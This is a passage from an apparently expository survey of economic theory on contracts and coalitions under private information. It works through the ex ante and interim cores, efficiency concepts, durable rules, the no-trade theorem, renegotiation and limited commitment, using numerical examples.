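| Trader 1 | 2 per unit of A; 1 per unit of B or C, for up to two units in total | 1 per unit of A; 0.8 for the first unit of B and 0.8 for the first unit of C |
| Traders 2 and 3 | 3 per unit of A; 2 per matched pair of one B and one C | Nothing for A; 1 per unit of B or C |

Each pair of traders can achieve an average total value of 4. Traders 1 and 2 do this by swapping everything they own in state 1, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5, and keeping what they own in state 2, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3. Trader 1 has no reason to lie, because in state 1 the two units of B are worth as much as the unit of A, while in state 2 they are worth only 0.8 and the unit of A is worth 1. Traders 2 and 3 can get 4 by exchanging one unit of B for one unit of C in both states.

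If every pair has to receive at least 4, the three traders together need at least 6, which is exactly what they could achieve if trader 1 could not lie. In state 1, trader 2 or 3 would get the A, and B and C would stay in matched pairs, for a total of 7. In state 2, trader 1 would keep the A and the others would keep B and C, for a total of 5. The core is therefore empty if trader 1's incentives cause any loss.

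For the outcome to be efficient in state 1, trader 1 must give up the A and receive x units each of B and C, where x is at most 1. Let b be the extra money that trader 1 receives for reporting state 1 rather than state 2.

- In state 1, a truthful report brings goods worth 2x, and a false one lets trader 1 keep an A worth 2. Truthfulness requires b ≥ 2 − 2x.
- In state 2, a truthful report lets trader 1 keep an A worth 1, and a false one brings goods worth 1.6x. Truthfulness requires b ≤ 1 − 1.6x.

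No b satisfies both conditions, because 2 − 2x is greater than 1 − 1.6x for every x between 0 and 1. A lottery over values of x does not help, since the gap remains after averaging.

Traders 1 and 2, as a pair, avoid this problem because trader 1 receives two units of the same good, which are of little use in state 2. With all three traders, efficiency requires keeping B and C together, and one unit of each is worth twice as much to trader 1 in state 2 as two units of B.

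The core stays empty after small changes in tastes, probabilities or endowments, as long as endowments do not depend on the state. This is consistent with the generic result, which relies on changes that make endowments differ across states. If trader 1 owned 1.01 units of A in state 2, the contract could require a deposit of 1.01 units with any report of state 2. Trader 1 could not make this deposit in state 1, and a bonus for reporting state 2 would prevent a false report of state 1. But the bonus may have to be large even if the difference in endowments is tiny. Forges and colleagues show that the core can be empty despite such differences when the traders' payments are limited.

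### Large economies with private information

When the state is verifiable, adding copies of each trader shrinks the core to the price equilibria. Forges, Heifetz and Minelli (2001), in *Incentive compatible core and competitive equilibria in differential information economies*, ask whether this still holds when contracts must be incentive compatible. In their model, traders buy and sell lotteries over bundles that depend on reported types, and supply has to match demand only on average. Price equilibria then exist and stay in the core however many copies of each trader we add. If types are independent and each trader's utility depends only on their own type, every allocation that stays in the core however many copies we add gives all traders the same utilities as some price equilibrium.

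Without this assumption, others can survive. In their counterexample, two people each own 1.5 units of a good and 1 unit of money. One person values x units of the good at ln x and the other at 2 ln x. Which of them values it more depends on which of two equally likely states occurs, and only person 1 learns the state. They can agree that whoever values the good more will buy half a unit from the other for half a unit of money, which raises each person's expected utility by 0.085.

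If we add a second pair whose state is independent of the first pair's, the core can contain a contract under which the first pair shares its gain equally while person 1 takes the whole gain in the second, although price equilibria cannot treat identical people so differently. Person 1 in the first pair could normally offer person 2 in the second a better deal. That doesn't work here because this person 1 knows only who values the good more in the first pair, which has no bearing on the tastes of person 2 in the second. If person 1 still has to gain 0.085, a coalition of these two leaves person 2 with nothing.

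McLean and Postlewaite (2003), in *Core Convergence with Asymmetric Information*, study the opposite case, in which everyone's utility depends on the same unobserved fact and each person receives a separate signal about it. As the number of traders grows, their combined signals reveal the fact almost exactly, and each trader's report matters less. Nearly everyone then gets almost the same expected utility from a core allocation as from some price equilibrium of the economy in which the fact is verifiable. Angeloni and Martins-da-Rocha (2009) also find conditions under which efficient allocations in large economies are incentive compatible, so traders can enforce the contracts in the core.

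### Who can sign before being informed?

The main objection to the ex ante core is that there may be no ex ante stage. Harsanyi already had this doubt about his own lottery. Forges attributes the objection to Roger Myerson, who has raised it in several papers.

Forges replies that institutions often sign before the relevant information exists. Norway and Switzerland, for example, decide whether to join a European Union research programme, and how much to pay, before they know how good the applicants will be. They have only statistics about laboratories and students. A public health authority can also decide how to test and compensate people before they know whether they are ill. Forges, Mertens and Vohra add the examples of insurance contracts and of research agreements that firms sign before they know what they will discover.

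These examples show that an ex ante stage can exist, but not that it is common. Firms that start a joint project may already know how good their own researchers are. In the health example, people who are unlikely to catch the disease may refuse to join the others. This is compatible with an ex ante analysis if everyone knows who faces the lower risk, because the core allows the low-risk group to object. If people privately know their own risk, the negotiation is already at the interim stage.

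The parties must also be unable to leave after learning their types. A state can meet this condition more easily than two private traders, because it can tax people who would rather opt out. The traders could instead each post a deposit when they sign. In the bilateral sale, no type expects to lose more than 1/12, so a forfeitable deposit of that size would keep both parties from leaving before they report their types. They could still agree to replace the contract once they know their types.

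If there is no ex ante stage, an outsider can still use an ex ante calculation to weigh the interests of the different types. This does not justify using the ex ante core, however, because an objection requires a coalition whose members can meet and commit before they are informed.

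## Efficiency judged at each stage, and whether an agreement survives to the next

Deposits can keep one party from leaving a contract, but they cannot stop all the parties from agreeing on a new one. People who signed ex ante may want a new contract once they know their types, but they will agree to one only if each expects to gain. That depends largely on whether the original contract is still efficient when judged at the later stage.

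### Six concepts of efficiency

Holmstrom and Myerson use the term *decision rules* for allocations that may use lotteries. A rule is efficient if no other feasible rule makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. People can make this judgment ex ante, at the interim stage or ex post. At each stage, the feasible rules can be all those that the available resources allow (*classical efficiency*) or only the incentive-compatible ones (*incentive efficiency*), which gives six concepts of efficiency.

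We can find the efficient rules by maximizing a weighted sum of utilities. The date determines what the weights, which are all positive, may depend on:

- Ex ante: Σ λᵢ Uᵢ(x), summing over players. Each player has one weight.
- Interim: Σ λᵢ(tᵢ) Uᵢ(x | tᵢ), summing over players and their types. Each type has its own weight.
- Ex post: Σ λᵢ(t) uᵢ(x(t), t), summing over players and states. A player's weight can differ from state to state.

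Any rule that maximizes such a sum over the feasible rules is efficient at that date. If there are finitely many types and outcomes and the rules may use lotteries, every efficient rule maximizes such a sum for some choice of weights.

A player's ex ante utility is the average of the interim utilities of the player's types, so an ex ante weighted sum of utilities is an interim sum with weights λᵢ(tᵢ) = λᵢ p(tᵢ). The interim sum is an ex post sum with weights λᵢ(t) = λᵢ(tᵢ) p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ). A rule that maximizes an ex ante sum therefore maximizes an interim sum, and a rule that maximizes an interim sum maximizes an ex post sum. So if every state has positive probability and the set of feasible rules stays the same, ex ante efficiency implies interim efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency.

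Wilson's example of three insured traders shows that neither implication can be reversed. Keeping their 5, 3 and 1 units is ex post efficient but not interim efficient, because the uninformed traders prefer the division into 5, 2 and 2. That division is interim efficient but not ex ante efficient, because before they learn anything, all three prefer 3 units each.

These are failures of the classical implications, since the state in that example is verifiable. For the incentive versions, suppose the seller of a van has no use for it. The van is worth either €9,000 or €3,000 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only she knows which. If the seller demands €9,000, he sells half the time and expects €4,500, and neither type of buyer gains anything. This rule is interim incentive efficient. To sell to a low-value buyer with probability q, the seller could charge her at most €3,000q. A high-value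 buyer could imitate her and gain €6,000q, so the seller would have to charge the high-value buyer €6,000q less, which is more than he would gain from the low-value buyer.

The rule is not ex ante incentive efficient. A compulsory sale at €5,000 would give the seller €500 more and the buyer an expected gain of €1,000, although a low-value buyer would lose €2,000. The rule is not ex post classically efficient either, because the seller sometimes keeps the van despite having no use for it. The chain of implications holds only among efficiency concepts with the same feasible rules.

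If everyone is risk-neutral and can transfer unlimited amounts of money, the three classical concepts coincide. They all require the rule to maximize total value in every state.

### Disagreement about the ex post stage

Holmstrom and Myerson set aside ex post incentive efficiency because all information is public by the ex post stage, so they see no reason to keep the incentive constraints. Čopič (2017), in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, objects that a rule that gives people reason to lie is not a real alternative to one that doesn't. In his view, "ex post" should describe a test that a rule has to pass in every state, whether or not anyone learns it.

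Čopič's test can also be used when nobody knows the prior. If one rule is better than another ex ante under every common prior that gives each state positive probability, it must be at least as good for every player in every state. Otherwise, some player would do worse under it in some state, and would also do worse ex ante under a prior that put nearly all the probability on that state. The differences between the three dates therefore disappear if an improvement has to hold under all these priors.

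### What the parties can commonly know to be better

Interim incentive efficiency is the natural standard when parties know their own types but cannot verify each other's. A buyer who knows her value is low will not accept a change that hurts her just because it would have helped her had her value been high. Even an outsider who wants to improve the contract without knowing anyone's type can be sure of harming no one only if the change leaves no type worse off.

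Holmstrom and Myerson show that an incentive-compatible rule is interim incentive efficient if and only if there is no common-knowledge event within which another incentive-compatible rule would make at least one of the types involved better off and none worse off.

Suppose there were such an event R and such an alternative. The parties could use the alternative inside R and keep the original rule outside it. To see that the combined rule is incentive compatible, consider what each player could gain by lying:

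- A player inside R knows that the others are inside it too. Reporting another type in R does not help, because the alternative is incentive compatible. Reporting a type outside R brings back the original rule, under which lying was no better than honesty, and honesty now pays at least as much as before.
- A player outside R knows that the others are also outside it. The original rule therefore applies whatever this player reports, and under that rule honesty was already best.

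The combined rule would therefore be feasible and make somebody better off and no type worse off, so the original rule was inefficient. The converse is immediate, because the set of all states is a common-knowledge event. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends the theorem to types that do not come from a prior. It also shows that we need to check only some of the commonly known events, termed "self-evident" in the paper.

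### An efficient rule that both parties would replace

The theorem does not prevent both parties from preferring another rule when this is not common knowledge. Holmstrom and Myerson illustrate this with two players who each have two equally likely types, a and b, drawn independently. They must choose A, B or C, and each player's payoff depends only on the player's own type:

| | Player 1, type a | Player 1, type b | Player 2, type a | Player 2, type b |
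|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

They consider this rule:

| | Player 2 reports a | Player 2 reports b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 reports a** | A | B |
| **Player 1 reports b** | C | B |

If the players could not lie about their types, they could raise their total payoff by choosing A whenever player 1 is type a. But player 2 of type a would then claim to be type b, to get A or B instead of A or C. Choosing B when player 1 reports a and player 2 reports b removes this incentive, because player 2 of type a now expects 1 from either report. No other incentive-compatible rule gives a higher sum of ex ante expected utilities, so this rule is both ex ante and interim incentive efficient.

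Suppose somebody proposes choosing A for certain before the players report. Player 1 of type a expects 1.5 from the rule and would get 2 from A. Both types of player 2 expect 1 from the rule and would also get 2 from A. If player 1 is of type a, both players will therefore vote for A. Player 2 can work out that only type a of player 1 would vote for A, but still has no reason to object, because when player 1 is of type a, player 2 expects at most 2 from the rule, which is no more than A gives.

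The unanimous vote does not contradict the theorem. Until the vote, player 2 thinks player 1 may be of type b, who would get nothing from A but expects 6.5 from the rule. The only common-knowledge event is the set of all four states, and A is not better for every type.

The proposal harms player 1 even when it fails. If player 1 votes against A, player 2 learns that player 1 is of type b. Player 2 of type a then expects C after an honest report and B after a lie, and so will lie. The outcome is B whatever player 2's type is, and player 1 gets 4 instead of the expected 6.5. A secret ballot would not help, because player 2 voted for A and so knows that player 1 voted against it.

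### Durable rules

To address this problem, Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if the players, whatever their types, would never vote unanimously for an alternative proposed by a neutral third party. A player's vote matters only if everyone else votes for the change, so a careful voter asks what the alternative would be worth if all the others wanted it. The owner of an envelope reasons similarly when asking why the other person is willing to swap.

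Holmstrom and Myerson prove that there are always rules that are both durable and incentive efficient. In their example, this is one:

| | Player 2 reports a | Player 2 reports b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 reports a** | A | A |
| **Player 1 reports b** | A or C, decided by a coin toss | B |

Player 1 of type a already gets the best possible outcome, so only type b could want a change. Once player 2 realises this, player 1 can gain only at player 2's expense. For example, player 2 of type a expects 1 from the coin toss, and any lottery over A, B and C that gives this type at least 1 gives player 1 no more than the coin toss does. Honest reporting also remains best even if the players learn each other's types beforehand, so anything a failed vote reveals gives them no reason to misreport.

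Durability has a cost in total payoff:

| | 1a expects | 1b expects | 2a expects | 2b expects | Sum of ex ante utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Durable rule | 2 | 4.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.625 |

The original rule is incentive compatible, but it isn't really available to parties who sign ex ante unless they can prevent a later vote.

The problem arises only when both sides have private information. Suppose only player 1 has private information, and some of player 1's types would join the other players in voting for an alternative. The players could write a new rule that uses the alternative for those types and the original rule for the rest. Player 1 would have no reason to lie under the new rule, since each type gets the option it prefers. The new rule would be better for everyone, so the original one was not interim incentive efficient. In the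 example with two informed players, this construction fails because player 2 also has to report.

### When the parties commit

Crawford asks when the parties commit to a mechanism. If they can agree before they have private information, one can argue in the spirit of the *Coase theorem*, the idea that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement, that the outcome will be incentive-efficient. If they already have private information, bargaining over the mechanism may reveal some of it, which can further restrict what they can achieve. Crawford characterizes these restrictions and compares them with Holmstrom and Myerson's.

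Crawford also finds that, with at least one set of rules for choosing a mechanism, parties who contract after learning their types can achieve the same incentive-efficient allocations as parties who commit beforehand. But this result cannot hold for every set of rules. In the bilateral sale, for instance, privately informed parties cannot reach the efficient outcome if each has the right to walk away.

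*Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) looks for mechanisms that withstand leaks of private information before play. It requires that each type receive the same expected payoff whatever has leaked. A player who alone learns everything therefore cannot gain from the leak, and the paper uses this fact to construct a leakage-proof mechanism. The requirement is demanding because fixing which outcome occurs in each state does not fix the payoffs if payments can vary. However, a seller's goal of maximizing revenue can help determine them.

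### Why new information may not lead to trade

A related theorem concerns traders who have already reached an efficient allocation and then receive private information. A grain trader may get a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season, for example, and wonder whether to speculate on it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove that the new information cannot make such traders want to trade, under three conditions:

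- The traders agree about how to interpret the information. A common prior is sufficient for this.
- The initial allocation is ex ante efficient.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone.

Risk-averse traders will then not trade, and risk-neutral ones will trade only if they are all indifferent. The proof resembles that of Holmstrom and Myerson's theorem. If it were common knowledge that a trade benefited everyone, the traders could have agreed in advance to carry it out in exactly those circumstances. This plan would have made somebody better off ex ante and nobody worse off, so the initial allocation could not have been efficient.

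Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet on whether some fact is true. Agent 1 wins if it is, and agent 2 wins if it is not. A signal takes a value from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Signal | Fact is true | Fact is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent 1's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, and agent 2's is {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Agent 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and thinks the fact is true with probability 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Agent 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and thinks the fact is false with probability 2/3, so both want to bet.

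They would also bet after one round of thinking about each other. Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 would accept at a signal of either 3 or 4, so agent 2's consent reveals nothing. Agent 2 reasons the same way.

A further round of inference changes the result. Agent 2 would refuse at a signal of 1, so an agent 1 who sees {1, 2} should infer from agent 2's consent that the signal is 2. The fact is then probably false, so agent 1 should refuse. By the same logic, agent 2 should refuse after seeing {4, 5}. This leaves 3 as the only signal at which both could accept. Each has a 50% chance of winning at that signal, so even slightly risk-averse agents will decline.

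### Objections to the no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey's result does not require a common prior. Traders may disagree about how likely the fact is, as long as they agree on how likely each signal is when the fact is true and when it is false. If they disagree about the signals, even public news can start a trade. Suppose two people think a gearbox is equally likely to be good or worn. One thinks the mechanic is right 80% of the time, and the other thinks the mechanic is guessing. After a favourable opinion, they put the probability of a good gearbox at 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, and would be willing to bet against each other.

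Morris, in *Trade and Information*, asks what could justify a common prior. One answer is that everybody had the same beliefs at an earlier ex ante stage, but Harsanyi doubted whether such a stage exists. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, therefore studies no-trade theorems for people with different priors and relates their priors to ex ante, interim and ex post efficiency.

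The efficient starting point is also a strong assumption. It is reasonable if the traders have already been able to buy and sell claims on everything that matters. Wilson's traders have not done so when they first meet at the interim stage, so they can agree on a contract that they all commonly know to be beneficial. The theorem rules out trades motivated only by differences in information, but people may still trade for insurance or because one of them has more use for a good.

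Interim efficiency, which is weaker than ex ante efficiency, is also enough for the argument when the traders have a common prior and can write contracts that depend on the whole state, because a trade that everyone commonly knew to be better would be an interim improvement. Once Wilson's traders hold 5, 2 and 2 units, they will not agree on another trade at the interim stage, although that allocation is not ex ante efficient. Koutsougeras and Yannelis (2017), in *A Note on Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, likewise restate the theorem after choosing among the definitions of efficiency for people with different information.

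The common knowledge condition excludes traders who stop reasoning after one round, as the bet shows. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* notes a version of the theorem without this condition, in which risk-averse traders with a common prior and an efficient initial allocation do not trade in a Nash equilibrium. But that version assumes that each trader correctly anticipates what the others will do, which is also demanding.

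Milgrom and Stokey use the theorem to question Hirshleifer's conclusion that one person can profit from advance news, because an attempt to trade would reveal the news and prices would adjust. They show that markets can reopen after the news at new prices that reveal everything the traders know together, even though nobody trades. In the example of the bet, if the signal is 4, the price of a claim that pays when the fact is true triples relative to the price of one that pays when it is false, because a signal of 4 is three times as likely when the fact is true.

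This raises the question of how information gets into prices if informed people do not trade. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes an answer, because traders with rational expectations can already calculate the equilibrium price. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledge that answering the question requires a model of how prices form, but say their theorem applies to every such model with rational expectations.

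### Renegotiating before and after the outcome

Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, distinguish two kinds of renegotiation by when they happen. In *interim renegotiation*, the parties can replace a mechanism after learning their types but before playing it. Durability tests whether a rule survives interim renegotiation. In *ex post renegotiation*, the parties can agree on a different outcome after playing the mechanism and seeing its outcome. They may still have private information at that point, so "ex post" here means after the mechanism is played, not after everyone knows the state.

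Holmstrom and Myerson's original rule fails both tests. If player 1 is of type a and player 2 is of type b, the outcome is B, which gives each of them 1. Both would get 2 from A, so they will switch. If player 2 of type a expects this switch, a false report of b leads to A or B, for an expected payoff of 1.5, while an honest report leads to A or C, for an expected payoff of only 1. The rule relied on an inefficient outcome to keep player 2 honest, and the players would renegotiate that outcome. The durable rule above also survives ex post renegotiation, because no outcome it produces can be improved for both players.

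An agreement can survive a vote beforehand but not renegotiation afterwards. Suppose a seller demands €9,000 for a van he has no use for, and only the buyer knows her value. No vote beforehand can replace this rule, because it is interim incentive efficient and only one side has private information. But if the buyer refuses to pay, the seller learns that her value is €3,000 and wants to lower the price. A high-value buyer who expects this will also refuse.

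If renegotiation is defined as a vote on a third party's proposals, a rule that passes the test is safe against every alternative. But Evans and Reiche point out that this definition does not describe how the parties would actually bargain. In their model, one of the parties makes the new proposal. A planner, such as a company's headquarters, sets a schedule of quantities and payments for a salesperson and a customer. Only the customer knows how much they value the product. After the customer chooses from the schedule, the salesperson can propose a new one, and the customer can accept it or keep the original deal.

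If customers chose honestly, the salesperson would learn their types and could use a second offer to take all the remaining gains from trade. Customers would therefore understate their demand. Evans and Reiche find that the planner can nonetheless achieve many of the results that would be possible if nobody could renegotiate. A smoothly increasing quantity schedule works if it meets these conditions:

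- The customer with the highest demand gets the efficient quantity, and no other customer gets more than the efficient quantity.
- Every customer gets at least as much as if the salesperson had made the only offer.
- The quantity does not rise too steeply with the customer's type. The limit depends on how common the different types are.

In equilibrium, customers choose at random among the reports at or below their true type. After any report, the salesperson knows only that the customer's type is at least that high, and does best by offering the original schedule again. The customer then picks the quantity the planner intended. Evans and Reiche prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome. Their result requires that only one side has private information and that the salesperson can commit to the second offer.

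### Designing for limited commitment

The customers' random reports show why the revelation principle fails in its usual form when a mechanism's designer cannot commit to what happens later. People have less reason to be honest if the designer may later use their reports against them. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) provides a version of the principle that applies when the designer can commit to today's mechanism but not to tomorrow's.

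In Doval and Skreta's version, the agent reports a type privately to the mechanism. The mechanism then produces a public message, which is a belief about the agent's type, and an outcome that depends on the report only through that message. They prove that these mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of more complicated ones, with the agent taking part and reporting honestly, and the message matching what the designer should believe after seeing it. The analyst can therefore choose how much the designer learns, subject to the usual truth-telling and participation constraints and to the condition that the designer will want to carry out the later steps.

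In the example of the van that is worthless to its seller, whether he can credibly promise to lower the price after a refusal depends on what he then believes about the buyer. Suppose he can make a final offer tomorrow. If he thinks the buyer has the high value with probability m, a price of €9,000 brings him €9,000m on average and a price of €3,000 brings €3,000 for certain, so he will ask for the lower price only if m is at most 1/3. He starts with m at 1/2, so the promise is not credible if no one buys today. If half of the high-value buyers buy today, the probability of a high value among the rest falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and the promise becomes credible.

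Doval and Skreta apply their method to a seller with one durable good and two periods to sell it. Skreta had found in 2006 that such a seller does best by posting a price in each period, but that analysis covered only mechanisms whose public message reveals what the buyer reported. With the wider class of mechanisms, the seller can earn strictly more by *rationing*, which means that a buyer who is willing to pay may still not get the good.

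## Coalitions that negotiate with private information when the state is revealed before delivery

At the ex ante stage, each coalition has a single set of expected utilities that it can secure. At the interim stage, what its members can secure depends on how much they tell each other. For example, the interim contract among Wilson's three insured traders lets the owner of 5 units keep them and gives each of the others 2 units.

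Suppose the state is a, which only Trader 1 recognises. Traders 1 and 2 own 8 units between them but receive only 7 under the contract. If Trader 1 reveals the state, they can leave Trader 3 out and take 5.5 and 2.5 units instead. If Trader 1 says nothing, Trader 2 still thinks the state may be c, and the two cannot find an alternative that suits them both whatever each has learned.

Game theorists normally use a *characteristic function* to list the payoffs that each coalition can secure for its members. Forges and Serrano question whether one such list is enough at the interim stage, because members might share all, some or none of their information, and each possibility could lead to a different set of payoffs. Definitions of the interim core must therefore specify what the members of a coalition can learn from each other. Unless noted otherwise, contracts in this section are delivered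 ex post and an enforcer can observe the state, so the contracts don't have to be measurable or incentive compatible.

### The naive objection

The simplest rule lets a coalition object whenever each member prefers the alternative given their own information. Lee and Volij call this a naive improvement and attribute the definition to Hahn and Yannelis. Let Pᵢ(t) be the cell of player i's partition that contains state t, and let Uᵢ(x | K) be the player's expected utility from x given that the state is in K. Coalition S has a *naive objection* to x in state t if it can carry out an allocation y such that

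Uᵢ(y | Pᵢ(t)) > Uᵢ(x | Pᵢ(t)) for every member i of S.

Swapping the envelopes of money meets this condition when they contain 4 and 8, since both people expect to gain. But the person with 8 should refuse, because someone with 16 would never swap. A person with 4 could gain only from someone with 8, and a person with 2 only from someone with 4, so by the same reasoning they should refuse too. Only a person with 1 still wants to swap, and nobody will swap with them.

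One might reply that the swap is not measurable, since a person with 4 would receive either 2 or 8. Lee and Volij answer that a sound definition of an objection should not depend on which contracts are allowed, and that similar examples exist with measurable contracts.

### Coarse and fine objections

Wilson proposed two definitions that avoid this mistake. Coalition S has a *coarse objection* to x if it can carry out an allocation y that every member prefers, given their own information, in every state of some common-knowledge event for S. The members therefore do not need to communicate, and they learn nothing new from agreeing.

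For a *fine objection*, the members can pool their information. S has a fine objection to x if its members can recognise some event E by pooling what they know, and can carry out an allocation y such that

Uᵢ(y | E ∩ Pᵢ(t)) > Uᵢ(x | E ∩ Pᵢ(t)) for every member i of S and every state t in E.

An allocation is in the *coarse core* if no coalition has a coarse objection to it, and in the *fine core* if no coalition has a fine objection to it. Every coarse objection is also a fine one, because members may pool their information but don't have to, so the fine core is contained in the coarse core.

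In the insurance example, the contract that gives the traders 5, 2 and 2 units is in the coarse core. The only common-knowledge event for Traders 1 and 2 is the set of all three states, so they would need an alternative that both prefer in every state. Together they own 8 units in state a, 6 in b and 4 in c. Trader 2 must get more than 5 in state b, which leaves Trader 1 with less than 1. Trader 1 cannot tell b from c and, with logarithmic utility, will prefer the alternative only if the product of the amounts in these two states is greater than 2 × 2 = 4. Trader 1 would therefore need more than 4 units in state c, but the pair owns only 4. The same argument applies to the other pairs.

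The contract is also interim efficient and acceptable to every type, so neither the whole group nor any single trader has a coarse objection to it.

The fine core of this economy is empty. Any two traders can identify the state by pooling their information. In state a, Traders 1 and 2 own 8 units, Traders 1 and 3 own 6, and Traders 2 and 3 own 4. If a contract gives the traders x₁, x₂ and x₃ in state a, no pair objects only if

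x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 6 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4.

Adding these conditions and dividing by two gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 9. Since there are only 9 units, each condition must hold with equality, and the only solution is 5, 3 and 1. The traders must therefore keep what they own in state a and, by the same reasoning, in b and c. But the whole group objects, because everyone prefers the insurance contract with a small fee for the owner of 5.

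The pairs can object because their members pool their information. The whole group can object only because its members do not pool theirs, since knowing the state would make insurance impossible. The fine core is empty because each coalition can communicate as much or as little as suits it.

Someone who owns nothing can also disrupt insurance by revealing the state. *The Type-Agent Core for Exchange Economies with Asymmetric Information*, by de Clippel, adapts an example of this from Wilson. Trader 1 owns $100 in the first of two equally likely states, and Trader 2 owns $100 in the second. Neither knows the state. Trader 3 knows it but never owns anything. All three have utility √x. The first two traders can insure each other by taking $50 each in both states. This contract is in the coarse core but not in the fine core, which is again empty. In the first state, Trader 3 could tell Trader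 1 the state, and the two could agree on $75 for Trader 1 and $25 for Trader 3.

### Why the coarse core is never empty

If traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral and their utilities are continuous, the coarse core contains at least one allocation. Wilson proves this by turning the economy into a larger game without private information. Askoura uses the same method.

1. **Split each trader by information.** Each pair (i, K), where K is a cell of trader i's partition, becomes a separate player. Wilson's three traders become six players. For example, one version of Trader 1 knows that the state is a, and the other knows that it is b or c. Each new player owns the original trader's goods in the states in K and cares only about those states.

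2. **Restrict the coalitions.** For each coalition S of original traders and each common-knowledge event F for S, admit the coalition of all the players (i, K) with i in S and K inside F. In the insurance example, two traders can act together only if both versions of each take part. Treat any other group as unable to secure more than zero utility for its members.

3. **State what Scarf's theorem requires.** A collection of coalitions is *balanced* if we can give each coalition S a positive weight δ(S) so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The three pairs of Wilson's traders, with a weight of 1/2 each, are an example. Scarf's theorem guarantees a nonempty core if, for every balanced collection, the whole group can match any list of utilities that each of the coalitions could secure for its own members. It also requires some technical conditions.

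4. **Average the coalitions' plans.** Give player j the weighted average Σ δ(S) yⱼ(S), where yⱼ(S) is what j would receive in coalition S and the sum is over the coalitions that contain j. These averages use exactly the goods that the whole group owns. Utilities are concave, so each player likes the average at least as much as the worst of the plans it combines.

5. **Put the traders back together.** Scarf's theorem now gives a core allocation of the new game. Combining the plans of each trader's different versions gives an allocation in the original economy. Nobody can have a coarse objection to it, because any such objection would come from one of the admitted coalitions.

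To illustrate the fourth step, suppose each pair of Wilson's traders would split its goods equally. In states a, b and c, Trader 1 would get 4, 3 and 2 units with Trader 2, or 3, 2 and 4 with Trader 3, for averages of 3.5, 2.5 and 3. Trader 2's averages are 3, 3.5 and 2.5, and Trader 3's are 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The three traders' averages add up to 9 in every state.

The method does not work for the fine core because a trader's information would depend on the coalition, and a single list of players cannot represent this. For example, Trader 2 knows that the state is *a* after pooling information with Trader 1, but thinks it may be *a* or *c* when insuring with the whole group.

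### Which contracts a small coalition can write

According to Askoura, Wilson's existence result depends on letting the whole group use everyone's pooled information, while smaller coalitions share nothing and negotiate only over common-knowledge events. Askoura says later writers have criticised this asymmetry as incoherent.

In the example with the informed outsider, suppose the whole group's transfers can depend on the state because Trader 3 knows it, but a smaller coalition's transfers can depend only on what all its members know. Traders 1 and 2 then cannot insure each other on their own. Without insurance, each has an expected utility of 5, the same as from $25 for certain. They would therefore accept a contract that gives them $26 each and Trader 3 the remaining $48, and no coalition could object.

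Askoura removes the asymmetry by letting every coalition's contracts depend on whatever its members will know at delivery, although members still value contracts by what they know when they negotiate. If the state will be public at delivery, Traders 1 and 2 can agree that whoever has $100 will give the other $50. They can do this without Trader 3, so they object to receiving only $26 each.

Askoura calls the resulting set of allocations the *interim core*. For exchange economies with ex post delivery, it is essentially the coarse core as defined by Lee and Volij and by de Clippel, because they also let every coalition write contracts that depend on the state. Askoura adds a justification for this rule based on the date of delivery, and extends the concept to interim delivery and to games in which outsiders can help or hurt a coalition.

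Askoura proves that the interim core is nonempty in four cases:

| | Ex post delivery | Interim delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Games in which outsiders' actions matter** | Each player's plan can depend on the whole state | Each player's plan must be measurable |
| **Exchange economies** | Traders may not know their own endowments until delivery | Traders know their own endowments, and consumption must be measurable |

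All four theorems assume finitely many players, finitely many information cells for each player, and concave utilities. Utilities need not be fully continuous, but they cannot drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of actions or bundles. In the games, action sets must also be compact and convex. For interim delivery, Askoura also assumes that a well-informed authority can enforce the contracts.

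With interim delivery, the interim core resembles the private core, in which each trader's own information determines what that trader receives. But in Yannelis's original definition of the private core, an objection must raise every member's interim utility in every state. Suppose that everyone would recognise one particular state if it occurred, and that no trader's utility in that state depends on how the goods are divided. No coalition can gain in that state, so no coalition can object, and the private core contains every feasible measurable allocation. Under Askoura's definition, traders who know that this state has not occurred can object on the basis of the remaining states.

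At the other extreme, Hahn and Yannelis's interim private core allows an objection if all the members would gain in even one state. This is the naive objection restricted to measurable contracts. Askoura gives an example with three traders who each own one unit of a good, and two equally likely states that only Trader 2 can distinguish. Traders 1 and 3 always get utility x from x units. Trader 2 gets utility x in state a but 1 − x in state b, where the good is a burden.

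Traders 1 and 3 will not accept less than one unit each. If either gets more than one unit, the other can join Trader 2 in state a and divide the excess. If everyone keeps one unit, Trader 2 can give half a unit to Trader 1 in state b, and both gain. Every allocation therefore fails Hahn and Yannelis's test. The endowment allocation is in Askoura's interim core, because Trader 1 cannot tell the states apart and would have to receive the extra half unit in state a as well, which would hurt Trader 2. The example relies on a good that Trader 2 wants to get rid of in one state but cannot throw away.

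### Objections that reveal information

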